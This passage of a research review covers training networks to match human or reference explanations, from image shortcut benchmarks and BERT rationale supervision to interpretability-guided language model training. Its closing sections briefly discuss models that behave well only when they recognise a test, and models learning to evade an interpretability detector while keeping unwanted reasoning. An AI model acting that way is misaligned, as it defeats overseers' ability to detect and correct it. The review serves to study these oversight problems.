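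With the same methods, better explanations went with better results, as expected, on artificial images where the network had to count crosses and a small box in a corner revealed the answer. One reason for the difference may be that the area inside the mask on the real X-rays also contains clues to the direction or the source. Viviano and colleagues add that a network may learn a pattern inside the mask and then respond to similar patterns outside it. The explanation would then look wrong even if the pattern was useful.

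The experiments used small data sets and extreme shifts, and Viviano and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from them. The researchers also tried penalty strengths only up to 10, while Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000. These values are not directly comparable because the strength depends on the units, but the 2017 penalty may have been too weak in these experiments. When the training and test data had the same mix of sources, the methods barely helped and sometimes reduced performance. ActDiff lowered the AUC on the heart task from 0.93 to 0.63.

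### A benchmark with three kinds of shortcut

In 2026, Dembinsky and colleagues tested the four VisFIS objectives on images in which they controlled the shortcut. Each image shows an item of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, resized, rotated and placed at a random position on a CIFAR-10 photograph. The network has to identify the item, and the item's outline provides an exact mask. Each version of the data set contains 20,000 training images.

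The shortcut was either a coloured square in the upper-left corner, the type of scene in the background photograph, or a colour tint over the whole image. It matched the item in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the shifted test, it matched in 10%, which is chance for ten classes. The researchers trained two networks, a ResNet18 with random initial weights and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They used each of the four objectives separately, then all four together.

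They measured four outcomes. The first was accuracy on the shifted test. The second was accuracy on images showing only the item, minus accuracy on images showing only the shortcut, which indicates what the network relies on. The third was plausibility, the share of attribution that falls on the item. The fourth was faithfulness, or how much sooner deleting an explanation's highest-ranked pixels changes the prediction than deleting its lowest-ranked ones. They computed plausibility and faithfulness for six explanation methods.

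Networks trained in the ordinary way learned the shortcuts, and their accuracy on the shifted test fell as the correlation grew stronger. Sufficiency, which trains on images of the item alone, gave the clearest improvement, raising accuracy on the shifted test by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. It also made the networks rely less on the shortcut and more on the item, mainly for coloured squares and strongly correlated backgrounds. Invariance and alignment raised accuracy on the shifted test by at most 1.6 points on average, although they increased the share of attribution on the item by up to 14 points.

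Uncertainty was the least reliable objective. It sometimes reduced accuracy on the shortcut alone, but often reduced accuracy on the item alone as well. The benefits of the four objectives did not add up when all four were combined, unlike in the tests by Ying and colleagues. No objective helped noticeably on images without a shortcut.

These gains are optimistic estimates because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty based on the model's accuracy on the shifted test. Even with this advantage, constraining the explanations changed behaviour only slightly.

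The improvement in plausibility also depended on how the researchers computed the explanations. They trained with plain input gradients, and the improvement carried over well to related methods such as integrated gradients, but less well to LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which change parts of the image and measure the effect on the output. Friedrich and colleagues had found a similar pattern on Decoy MNIST, where each penalty worked best on the type of explanation it penalised.

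Low agreement with human masks can still be a useful warning sign in networks that weren't trained to agree. In *Explanation Alignment* (2024), Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan trained a network on images of digits with a coloured square that revealed the answer. Its accuracy was 99.6% with those squares and 46.1% when their colours were random. Its most important pixel was on the digit in only 4.8% of images, compared with 69.9% for a network trained with random colours. The explanations therefore revealed the shortcut without a test on images with changed colours. Once training rewards agreement, a high score no longer means the same thing. Dembinsky and colleagues describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less informative when people optimise it.

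### Better behaviour with lower measured faithfulness

The four measures conflicted most clearly when Dembinsky and colleagues trained the ResNet18 with all four objectives on images whose coloured square matched the item 95% of the time. Accuracy on the shifted test rose, the network recognised more items without the square and relied less on the square alone, and its explanations became more plausible. But measured faithfulness fell across the explanation methods.

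Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training shifted the network's explanations towards the item more than it shifted its behaviour. The original network relied heavily on the square, so an explanation that highlighted the square was faithful. After training, the explanations highlighted the item, but the network may still have been partly sensitive to the square.

The way they calculate faithfulness allows another reading. The score is

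Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³,

where n is the number of deletion steps. Mᵢ is 1 if the prediction is unchanged after i steps that delete the most important pixels first, and 0 otherwise. Lᵢ is the same for deleting the least important pixels first. The cubed factor gives early steps much more weight. With 20 steps, the first has a weight of 1 and the tenth a weight of 0.17.

Suppose one network uses only the square, which disappears in the first step. Another can recognise the item from any part of it, and the item covers a quarter of the image, so this network keeps its prediction until the fifth step. Both have perfect explanations, and when the irrelevant pixels go first, both keep their predictions until the last step. The first network scores 5.5 and the second 2.3 (own calculation). A network that switches from a small shortcut to a larger object can therefore score lower even if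 its explanation is perfect.

The result for sufficiency, which means training on the item alone, fits this reading. On images with strongly correlated backgrounds, this training improved accuracy under distribution shift and increased reliance on the item, but lowered measured faithfulness for all six explanation methods. Sufficiency does not constrain explanations, so the drop cannot come from a penalty that changed explanations more than behaviour. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that the faithfulness score measures sensitivity to one kind of deletion and does not show that a network uses the right evidence.

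### Shortcuts that cover the whole image

None of the objectives worked reliably against the colour tint. A mask separates relevant from irrelevant parts of the image by position, but the tint also covers the item. If the tint matches the item in 95% of the training images, it still matches after the sufficiency objective removes everything except the item, so the network can keep using it.

Constraining the explanation has the same weakness. A network that reads the tint from the item's own pixels has its attribution entirely inside the mask, so neither invariance nor alignment penalises it. Uncertainty discourages the network from using the tint when the item is missing, but the network can still use it when the item is present. Compared with sufficiency, invariance and alignment did better here than on the other shortcuts, mostly because sufficiency helped less.

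Randomising the tint during training would break its link to the label. But the developer would have to know that colour is the shortcut, and a mask of the item does not show this.

### Limits of the benchmark and evidence for explanation penalties

The benchmark by Dembinsky and colleagues uses artificial images, and natural shortcuts may be harder to separate from the relevant evidence. The researchers did not tune the strengths of the four objectives together, so the combined method might do better than their results suggest. The only explanation method they used during training was the plain input gradient at each training image. A different penalty might have changed behaviour more, since Ghitu and colleagues search for large gradients around each image and report 20% fewer errors than earlier methods.

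Other recent work is more favourable to training on explanations. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) reports that guiding networks with human importance maps improves generalisation, and tests the approach on computer-generated faces and fake iris images unlike those in training. *CAMAL* (2026) trains networks to attend to regions marked by segmentation masks. It reports consistent improvements in the plausibility and faithfulness of attention, but smaller gains in task performance that depended on the setting.

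References from physics might work better than outlines of objects, because they describe what produces the right answer. Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025), in *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, trained networks to locate a crack's tip from measurements of how a metal surface moves under load. They used a standard formula for the stress around a crack tip and took the area of high stress as the reference. One version marked this area with ones and zeros, and the other graded it by the amount of stress. As controls, they used two misleading references that pointed to corners of the image.

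The table gives averages over ten networks for each reference. Reliability is the percentage of outputs with exactly one connected region marked as the crack tip, measured on specimens that differed strongly from the training data. The last column gives deletion test results before and after training with the reference, and lower values mean more faithful explanations.

| Reference | Validation loss | Reliability | Deletion score, before and after |
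|---|---|---|---|
| Stress, ones and zeros | 0.67 | 94 | 0.51, 0.36 |
| Stress, graded | 0.67 | 67 | 0.47, 0.31 |
| One corner | 0.70 | 78 | 0.47, 0.59 |
| Two corners, graded | 0.72 | 85 | 0.52, 0.55 |
| None | 0.72 | 86 | 0.60, 0.60 |

Both physical references lowered the validation loss and made the explanations more faithful, while the misleading ones made them less faithful. The reference with ones and zeros also gave the most reliable results under the shift, which supports the view that a well-founded reference can improve both explanations and behaviour. But the graded version, which contains the same physics in more detail, was less reliable on average than using no reference, and its results varied widely between networks. Reliability is also a limited measure, because a single region in the wrong place counts as a success.

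Explanations can also change greatly without a matching change in behaviour. Networks trained with the misleading references had explanations that highlighted corners of the image, but on validation data these networks located crack tips about as well as networks trained without a reference. Talies and colleagues suggest that even the misleading references may have helped slightly by steering the networks away from noisy measurements along the crack.

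## Text experiments with human rationales

Researchers have trained text classifiers to rely on words that people highlighted as the reason for a label. As in the image experiments, they wanted to know whether the penalty changes what the classifier relies on, and whether random references would work just as well.

### From highlighted words to a loss

Many of these experiments use BERT, a language model from 2018 with about 110 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. BERT splits a text into tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers. Each of its 12 layers updates every list by mixing in information from the others, in proportions called attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1 for each list. Each layer has 12 sets of these attention weights, called heads. BERT adds a special token at the start of the text and predicts the label from that token's final list.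 Attention supervision usually acts on the weights that determine how much each word contributes to the special token's list.

*BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the procedure with the review "I hate this movie". An annotator labels it negative and highlights "hate", which gives the mask (0, 1, 0, 0). The developer then turns the mask into a target whose values add up to 1, as attention weights do. Dividing by the number of highlighted words leaves this mask unchanged, while softmax turns it into (0.17, 0.48, 0.17, 0.17). The softmax target is milder because it leaves more than half of the attention on the other words.

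Suppose the model's attention weights are (0.125, 0.375, 0.25, 0.25). Their mean squared difference from the softmax target is about 0.006. If the model gives the label "negative" a probability of 0.85, the cross-entropy is 0.16. With λ = 10, the total loss is 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.22 (own calculation). Training can lower this loss by moving attention to "hate" or by raising the probability of "negative".

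The right λ depends heavily on text length. In a review of 400 words with 40 highlighted, the softmax targets are only about 0.006 for each highlighted word and 0.002 for each of the others. Even if the model spreads its attention evenly, the mean squared difference from these targets is about one millionth. Herrewijnen and colleagues found that the best λ varied widely across data sets and ways of measuring the difference.

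A developer can also score each word by multiplying each number that represents it by that number's gradient and adding up the products. These scores don't have to add up to 1, and the developer can compare them with the mask directly. If the four words score (0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.4), the mean absolute difference from (0, 1, 0, 0) is 0.25. This penalty requires a second differentiation, which attention supervision avoids because the model computes its attention weights anyway.

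Attention in the upper layers is an imperfect measure of how much the model relies on each word, because the numbers at each position already contain information from other words. The special token can attend only to the position of "hate" and still pick up information about "movie".

### ER-Test

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on short extracts from film reviews, then tested them on other kinds of review without further training. The highlights came from older ratings of individual phrases in the extracts. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. The "order" penalty requires only that every highlighted word score higher than every unhighlighted word.

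| Penalty | Film extracts (ordinary test) | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| Gradient × input, absolute difference | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| Attention, squared difference | 94.7 | 91.9 | 94.7 | 95.8 |
| Gradient × input, order | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 |

The methods performed almost equally on the ordinary test, while the shifted tests showed both gains and losses. The largest gain is uncertain because the unpenalised classifier's accuracy on long reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across runs.

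The ranking changed on another task, in which the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The order penalty worked best on this task, raising the F1 score from 46.2% to 55.3% on the shifted test and from 76.2% to 79.1% on the ordinary test. The paper's summary that such penalties have little effect on ordinary tests therefore fits the reviews better than this task.

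Joshi and colleagues also tried annotating only some of the extracts. With highlights on a random 5%, accuracy on the three shifted tests was 91.6%, 93.4% and 92.4%, better than with no penalty. Choosing the 5% for which the unpenalised classifier's top attribution scores were lowest gave 92.4%, 94.3% and 96.5%, about as good as annotating everything. But highlights on a random 50% gave 90.3%, 91.9% and 89.8%, no better than having no highlights. This may be noise, since there were only three runs, but if the gains came from the information in the highlights, one would expect a random 50% to help at least as much as a random 5%.

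On the three shifted tests, a general list of sentiment words worked at least as well as highlights for each extract. It did worse on texts that researchers had edited to change the correct label, where the meaning depends more on context.

Highlighting was also faster than labelling. Crowdworkers took an average of 110 seconds to highlight an already labelled extract and 141 seconds to label a new one. Starting from 1,000 labelled extracts, half an hour of highlighting (49 extracts, by the paper's conversion rates) improved accuracy on shifted data about as much as 24 hours of labelling (about 1,850 extracts). The benefit of highlighting soon levelled off. None of these comparisons includes random words as a control, so the penalty itself may have produced some of the gains.

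### Checking with attributions not used in training

If a penalty makes a classifier rely more on the highlighted words, attribution methods not used in training should also give those words higher scores. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) tested this with the same base model and film extracts, using 15 runs per setting.

They trained with three attributions: attention in the top layer, gradient times input, and attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers. They also examined the trained classifiers with methods too slow for training, such as DecompX, which tracks each word's contribution through the whole network. For each attribution, they calculated the AUC for telling highlighted words from the others, where guessing would score 50%.

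They used two forms of training. In the usual form, they added the penalty to the loss and chose λ by how well the model classified. In the constrained form, they minimised the prediction loss while keeping the penalty close to the lowest value the model could reach.

The middle four columns of the table give this AUC in per cent. The last two give F1 on film extracts and the average F1 on four shifted sets of reviews, which was calculated for this report.

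| Training | Attention | Rollout | Gradient × input | DecompX | Ordinary F1 | Shifted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 90.1 |
| Attention, usual | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Rollout, usual | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 90.9 |
| Gradient × input, usual | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 57.6 | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Attention, constrained | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 89.8 |
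| Rollout, constrained | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 88.1 |
| Gradient × input, constrained | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 82.0 |

The usual attention penalty more than doubled the agreement between attention and the highlights, but agreement barely changed for the other attribution methods in the table. For one further method, ALTI, it rose from 59.0% to 64.5%. Within the network, agreement improved only in the top layer. Training had apparently reduced the penalty by redirecting attention in that layer, while the lower layers mixed the words as before.

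This classifier also had the best average on shifted data, but there was no clear evidence that it relied more on the highlighted words. Part of the improvement came from having fewer very poor runs.

Rollout and gradient times input are harder to satisfy in this way because they depend on the whole network. In the usual training, the penalties on them stayed far above the lowest values the model could reach. Constrained training lowered these penalties, and every attribution then agreed more with the highlights, but F1 fell on the ordinary test set and on all four shifted sets. Ferreira and colleagues also could not use the agreement between a classifier's attributions and the highlights to predict how well it would do on shifted data.

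These results count against the idea that the gains on shifted data come from relying more on human-chosen words. But they come from one base model and one task, and the constraint was extreme. A classifier that has to rely almost entirely on highlighted words loses whatever the annotators left out. Ferreira and colleagues suggest looking for a better balance, for example by learning which layers to supervise.

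### Random words as references

Herrewijnen and colleagues added the control missing from earlier text experiments. For each training text, they picked as many random words as the annotator had highlighted, avoiding the highlighted ones where possible. They trained BERT and a newer model, DeBERTa, to judge the sentiment of reviews, detect hate speech, and decide whether a text is for or against a given topic.

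Attention supervision helped most when there were only 100 or 200 training examples, and it improved performance under distribution shift on every data set except the one for hate speech. But training attention on random words often helped as much as training it on human highlights, as random cues did in visual question answering. Supervision changed the attention weights but had little effect on SHAP explanations computed after training.

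They suspect that the penalty acts as noise that makes memorising the training data harder. To test this, they shuffled the labels, so that a model could fit them only by memorising. Without a penalty, BERT began memorising after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. With the penalty, neither did, and the training curves for human and random words were similar. A penalty that spread attention evenly over all words performed about the same as no penalty, so not every constraint on attention has this effect.

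Human highlights did better against a planted shortcut. The researchers edited some of 500 film reviews so that sentences ended with exclamation marks in positive reviews and question marks in negative ones. They then tested the models on reviews with the marks swapped and on unmodified reviews. The table gives F1 in per cent, averaged over three runs, for one measure of the attention difference per model.

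| Model, share of training reviews changed | Swapped: no penalty | Swapped: random words | Swapped: human words | Unmodified: no penalty | Unmodified: random words | Unmodified: human words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 25% | 7 | 9 | 27 | 89 | 86 | 90 |
| BERT, 50% | 0 | 0 | 7 | 83 | 80 | 86 |
| BERT, 75% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 55 | 57 | 83 |
| DeBERTa, 25% | 51 | 52 | 73 | 89 | 94 | 89 |
| DeBERTa, 50% | 16 | 21 | 30 | 90 | 94 | 95 |
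| DeBERTa, 75% | 5 | 20 | 37 | 88 | 93 | 94 |

The random words never included exclamation or question marks, so both penalties drew attention away from the shortcut. The human words must therefore have worked better because of which other words they directed attention to. This is good evidence that the content of a rationale can change a model's behaviour.

BERT still followed the punctuation in most of the swapped reviews, and its clearest gain was on unmodified reviews when 75% of the training reviews had been changed. The advantage of human words over random words also depended on the loss. DeBERTa scored the same with both when the researchers used the squared difference. A larger λ made human words more effective against the shortcut, but the SHAP explanations did not reflect the improvement.

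### Rationales that are sufficient for the label

Perhaps human highlights would help more if they contained enough information for the model to predict the label. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested this idea using a common measure called sufficiency:

sufficiency = p(correct label | full text) − p(correct label | highlighted words only).

If a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.85 for "I hate this movie" and 0.80 for the highlighted word "hate" alone, the difference is 0.05. The difference is near zero when the highlighted words are enough for the prediction, and it grows as the rest of the text contributes more.

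Kamp and colleagues trained four small language models on 14 tasks drawn from six data sets, with and without attention supervision. Supervision raised the average F1 score on 6 tasks for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo. The gains were consistent across runs on about 5 of those tasks for BERT, 3 for Pythia, 2 for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo.

One data set allowed a test of whether the models could recognise arguments on topics absent from training. Supervision raised BERT's F1 by 14% on new topics and by 1% on familiar ones, but the other three models did not benefit on new topics. This comparison also lacked a control with random words.

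If sufficient rationales were better training signals, gains should have been larger on data sets with sufficiency values near or below zero. For BERT, the correlation between sufficiency values and gains was −0.49, which is in the expected direction, but it was calculated from six data points and is not significant. The other models showed at most a weak relation.

On individual texts the pattern tended to reverse, with better predictions where the highlighted words were less sufficient. This follows partly from the formula. The difference can be 0.6 only if the model gives the correct label a probability of at least 0.6 on the full text, so in a two-class task its prediction for that text must be right. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the measure mainly reflects how the rest of the text affects the prediction, and is a poor guide for choosing which rationales to train on.

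They also compared two ways of combining highlights from several annotators of hate speech. Training on every word that any annotator had highlighted mostly worked better than training on only the words they had all highlighted, so words that some annotators leave out can still be useful.

### Agreement with annotators in hate-speech detection

In their AAAI 2026 paper, *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) report a large improvement in explanations. They trained BERT to classify about 20,000 social media posts as normal, offensive or hateful, and supervised just one of its 144 attention heads. The table shows how the penalty's weight affects the scores, which are all in per cent. The overlap score counts a match when more than half of the words highlighted by either the model or the annotators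 were highlighted by both.

| Weight | F1 | Accuracy | Overlap with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.1 | 68.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.05 | 67.0 | 67.9 | 39.7 |
| 1 | 68.5 | 68.9 | 50.3 |
| 10 | 68.3 | 69.5 | 53.7 |
| 100 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 57.2 |

The gain is almost entirely in agreement with the annotators. Even the smallest penalty raised the overlap twentyfold while F1 stayed the same. At higher weights, F1 changed by not much more than 1.0 point, its standard deviation across runs at a weight of 10. Over five runs at that weight, the overlap averaged 53.9%, 2.4 times the best earlier result in the comparison.

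Eilertsen and colleagues measured the overlap on the same head that they supervised and left the other 143 heads unconstrained. Tests of faithfulness gave mixed results. Removing the highlighted words lowered the model's confidence by 0.417, compared with 0.447 for an ordinary BERT, so by this measure its explanations were slightly less faithful. Keeping only the highlighted words preserved confidence better than in ordinary BERT. They report no test on shifted data and no comparison with random words. Results were similar on Portuguese comments, where F1 stayed between 90% and 92% at every weight while the overlap rose from 0% to 75%.

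Agreement with annotators is also an uncertain goal when they disagree with each other. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that different annotators' highlights in the English posts overlapped by only 35% on average. They retrained the classifier with several kinds of reference, including majority highlights and randomly sampled words. On the English posts, accuracy was 69.6% with majority highlights and 65.9% with random words. On the Portuguese comments, it was 90.4% with either.

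However, the random version is an imperfect control, because its sample probably included many highlighted words. On the English posts, its overlap with the annotators was 55.7%, slightly higher than the majority-highlight version's, and truly random words would be unlikely to produce that. Muscato and colleagues also used only one random seed.

### References from a language model

A large language model can supply word scores in place of annotators. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* uses such scores to train RoBERTa, a compact relative of BERT, to recognise what a user wants from a request. Some classes are hard to tell apart. For example, requests to set an alarm and requests to check one both contain "alarm", so a reference that highlights this word does not help separate them.

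The method gives the request and the full list of classes to Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. It then scores the words much as LIME does, by hiding some of them and fitting a linear model to the resulting predictions. It combines these scores with both ordinary LIME scores from Llama and integrated gradients from a RoBERTa trained the usual way. Finally, it trains a new RoBERTa so that its integrated gradients match the combined scores.

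The table shows percentage accuracy on 77 kinds of banking request. GPT-4o created the altered requests by adding or substituting keywords from another class.

| Reference | Ordinary, 5 examples per class | Altered, 5 examples per class | Ordinary, full data | Altered, full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 53.8 | 92.6 | 70.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 79.1 | 56.6 | 93.0 | 77.9 |
| LIME | 78.5 | 57.0 | 92.8 | 75.9 |
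| Scores using the class list | 78.8 | 57.2 | 93.4 | 78.2 |
| All three | 78.6 | 58.1 | 93.5 | 85.0 |

These gains are in accuracy on both ordinary and altered requests. On two other data sets with five examples per class, the combined reference raised accuracy by 3.5 and 1.7 points on ordinary requests and by 8.3 and 3.0 points on altered ones.

The paper reports no results with random references, but the integrated gradients serve as a partial control. They come from a RoBERTa trained on the same labels, so they add no outside knowledge about the task. On the banking data with five examples per class, they produced the whole gain on ordinary requests and about two thirds of the gain on altered ones. With full data, they produced about half of the gain on altered requests. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the extra constraint on training rather than from the language model's knowledge.

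The combined reference has its clearest advantage on the altered requests, but that test favours it because the researchers chose the keywords for the alterations using the same class-list scores they used in training. The original labels may also no longer be correct where GPT-4o replaced the original keywords.

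## Guiding language model training with interpretability

The experiments so far applied penalties to models with one narrow task. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, face the same problem with general language models. Developers train these models mainly on their behaviour, by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly. A model might behave well because it has learned to do so in general, or only because it recognises that someone is testing it. It earns the same reward either way, just as the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) fit the same labels in the two-feature model. Neel Nanda (2026) argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that such differences may be much easier to specify with a model's internals than with its behaviour.

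### Practising with imperfect tools

Many alignment proposals have developers use interpretability tools to guide training, and they usually assume tools that trace a model's internal computations. Quintin Pope pointed out in 2022 that developers could not yet use such tools to supervise a full training run, but could use penalties on input attributions. He expected many alignment researchers to find input attributions too crude, but he also expected later tools to have faults that training could exploit. Work on explanation penalties, including explanatory interactive learning, would let researchers practise with imperfect tools now. They could learn, for example, how to measure what a penalty has changed or how to help people supervise many explanations. Such work has already found that random cues improved accuracy in visual question answering as much as human ones did.

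After reviewing the field, Pope concluded that developers should also train a model to fit the explanation method, whereas he had previously assumed that a good method should be correct for any model. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the model that a method explains best, and extra loss terms can bring the model closer to it. For instance, changing low-scoring features should affect the output less than changing high-scoring ones, and training can encourage this. The network with bumps around its training points would fail this test, because its gradient for the shortcut is zero but changing the shortcut reverses the prediction. Passing the test rules out many wrong explanations but does not guarantee correct ones.

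Pope noticed this practice in many of the best-performing methods. One of them trained a network on simulated control tasks to base its value estimates only on pixels with high attributions and to predict its own attributions. The reported gains under visual changes were so large that he suspected they had another cause.

He also proposed a way to rank explanation methods. People mark every feature in a data set that could reveal the label, and the model is penalised for using those features until the method gives them almost no importance. If the model is still accurate, it must be using them in a way that the method misses. A method therefore ranks higher if the model's accuracy falls further. Input gradients would rank badly if the model could use features in the way the curved asthma term does.

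### From input features to internal ones

No single word makes an answer flattering or deceptive, so masks over words can't capture most of what alignment researchers care about. Researchers instead look at the model's activations for each token. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of activations. To score a concept, a developer multiplies each activation by the matching entry of the concept's direction and adds up the products. If the activations are (3, 1) and the direction for flattery is (0.6, 0.8), the score is 2.6 (own calculation).

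A developer can find a direction by averaging the activations for flattering answers and subtracting the average for neutral ones. They can also train a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept from the activations. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, called features, without labelled examples. It approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few features. Researchers then name each feature after the texts that activate it.

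These internal scores can also be unfaithful. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) points out that a probe shows only that the activations contain some information. The probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model never uses that information.

### Choosing what to learn from an example

*Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes using such features to control what a model learns from each training example. In its example, training a model on many texts that do basic maths in the style of a pirate makes it better at maths, but also teaches it to talk like a pirate all the time.

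To see which concepts an update would affect, Goodfire calculates a score for each feature k of a sparse autoencoder:

scoreₖ = average over tokens t of aₖ(t) × (dₖ · g(t)).

Here dₖ is the feature's direction, aₖ(t) is how active the feature is at token t, and g(t) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at that token. The score is calculated the same way as gradient times input, but for internal features and the loss instead of input features and the output. As a made-up example, if the pirate feature's activity is 3 and dₖ · g = −0.4, its score is −1.2. The negative sign means strengthening the feature would lower the loss.

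A developer, or another language model working from written principles, could then choose to keep the maths and discard the pirate style. Goodfire reports that simply removing the pirate direction from the gradient fails, because the data still reward pirate-speak and the model learns to express it in another way. The company therefore looks for methods that don't work against the training objective. The essay names several methods as inspiration but does not specify an algorithm for the pirate example. Goodfire acknowledges that a developer could solve this example by ordinary means, such as using pairs of answers with and without pirate-speak. It hopes its approach would require no extra data and would let the developer choose what to keep from each example separately.

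### Predicting and changing what preference data teach

A larger test from Goodfire followed in June 2026. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, studied preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the one marked as better. In theory, the best model after such training is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀(y|x) is the original probability of answer y to prompt x, r is the reward, and β sets how strongly training discourages departures from the original model. Bhalla and colleagues treat the reward as a sum of terms log cᵢ(x, y), one for each concept that the preferred answers tend to express.

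If β is 1 and two answers start out equally likely and differ only in their emoji scores, 0.8 and 0.2, the model is four times as likely to give the first answer after training. Subtracting the logarithm of the emoji score from the reward makes the two equally likely again (own calculation).

The researchers compared four ways of removing a concept from what the model learns:

- Data filtering removes examples, or single tokens, in which the concept explains the preference.
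- Inoculation prompting asks for the concept in the training prompts, so that the model does not learn to produce it unprompted.
- Activation steering adds the concept's direction to the activations during training, for the same reason.
- Reward shaping subtracts a multiple of the concept's score from the reward.

The reference in each case is the developer's list of concepts that the model should or should not learn. To help draw up this list, Bhalla and colleagues predicted what Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, would learn from Dolci, a public collection of preference pairs. They grouped related features into clusters and measured how much more often each cluster was active in preferred answers than in rejected ones. They then trained the model and compared its answers before and after. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the clusters changed, or 58% when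 they were made for particular kinds of prompt. These tests used prompts from Dolci, so they don't measure how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

The analysis also showed that Dolci contained responses that complied with unsafe requests. As expected, training on Dolci made models refuse fewer harmful requests. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion weights, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently corrected this without increasing refusals of harmless requests. The researchers left inoculation prompting out of this comparison because it gave no consistent improvement.

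Changing one concept without affecting others was harder. Targeting one of five formatting habits, such as bold text or emoji, usually changed the other four as well. Using features from sparse autoencoders affected the other habits less, but also reduced formatting less overall. The formula assumes that concepts are independent, which formatting habits are not.

The researchers also targeted four behaviours tied to particular prompts, including flattery in answers about physics and made-up links in answers on sensitive topics. The best method reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in made-up links was statistically significant. Filtering out questionable fan fiction did not stop the model from writing more of it. An earlier stage of training had included a much larger group of such texts, and learning to write more fan fiction in general may have led the model to write more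 of this kind too.

These experiments measured behaviour, for example by searching answers for bold text or counting refusals. They therefore avoid a problem in the image experiments, where a model's explanations could look plausible without its behaviour having changed. They also show that a developer can identify something unwanted that the data teaches and still be unable to remove it cleanly.

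### Whether training wears out the signal

Critics worry that training on an interpretability signal will eventually make the signal useless. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (Benson, 2026), a question on an online forum, describes how a developer could detect and penalise unwanted reasoning, and the model could learn to reason in the same way without triggering the detector. The attention penalty on film reviews, which changed attention but hardly any other attribution, was a milder case of this problem.

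The developer might also lose an independent check. Some researchers want to keep interpretability as a held-out test, used only to audit finished models. If training has already optimised the interpretability signal, a clean result might mean either that the model is safe or that the unwanted reasoning has moved. One reply to Benson argues that splitting the gradient into features does not help unless the developer understands all of them, because the training pressure moves to the parts nobody understands.

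Goodfire agrees that differentiating through a probe to suppress a behaviour makes the probe lose its effectiveness. It proposes running the probe on a frozen copy of the model and using its score only as a reward. To keep an independent check, developers could use fast interpretability tools in training and slower, more thorough ones in testing. Goodfire admits that these solutions are still hypothetical and need extensive tests, and that the tools may share assumptions, which would make the check less independent.

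Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the danger depends on whether the model can do well on its task without evading the signal. If it can't, the signal must be very robust. Otherwise, the signal only has to make evasion less attractive than another good solution, which is why even a weak penalty was enough in the two-feature model. Nanda worries more about regularly retraining the probe, which could produce models whose activations no probe can read. If the probe is frozen, a developer can probably train a new one afterwards. He adds that interpretability has not yet proved reliable as a final test, so it is unclear how much developers would lose.

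A commenter on his post objects that companies will use a technique that seems to work unless someone proves that it hides the problem. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) accepts the case against using the technique straightforwardly on language models but defends research into other forms. It compares them to human compassion, in which just believing that a distant friend is suffering can trigger the brain's reward system.

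The main evidence for Goodfire's reply comes from *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), which trained the open model Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims. The paper's probes learned to imitate a larger model that checked facts by web search. When some probes flagged a doubtful claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it, and other probes scored its retractions and corrections. These reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma.

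The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of these 58 percentage points, 10 came from a lower error rate in the trained model's own writing. Another 35 came from inserting its corrections into the text, which reduced errors in what followed, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no training, the original model made about 31% fewer false claims. Much of the benefit therefore came from checking the model as it wrote, without changing its weights.

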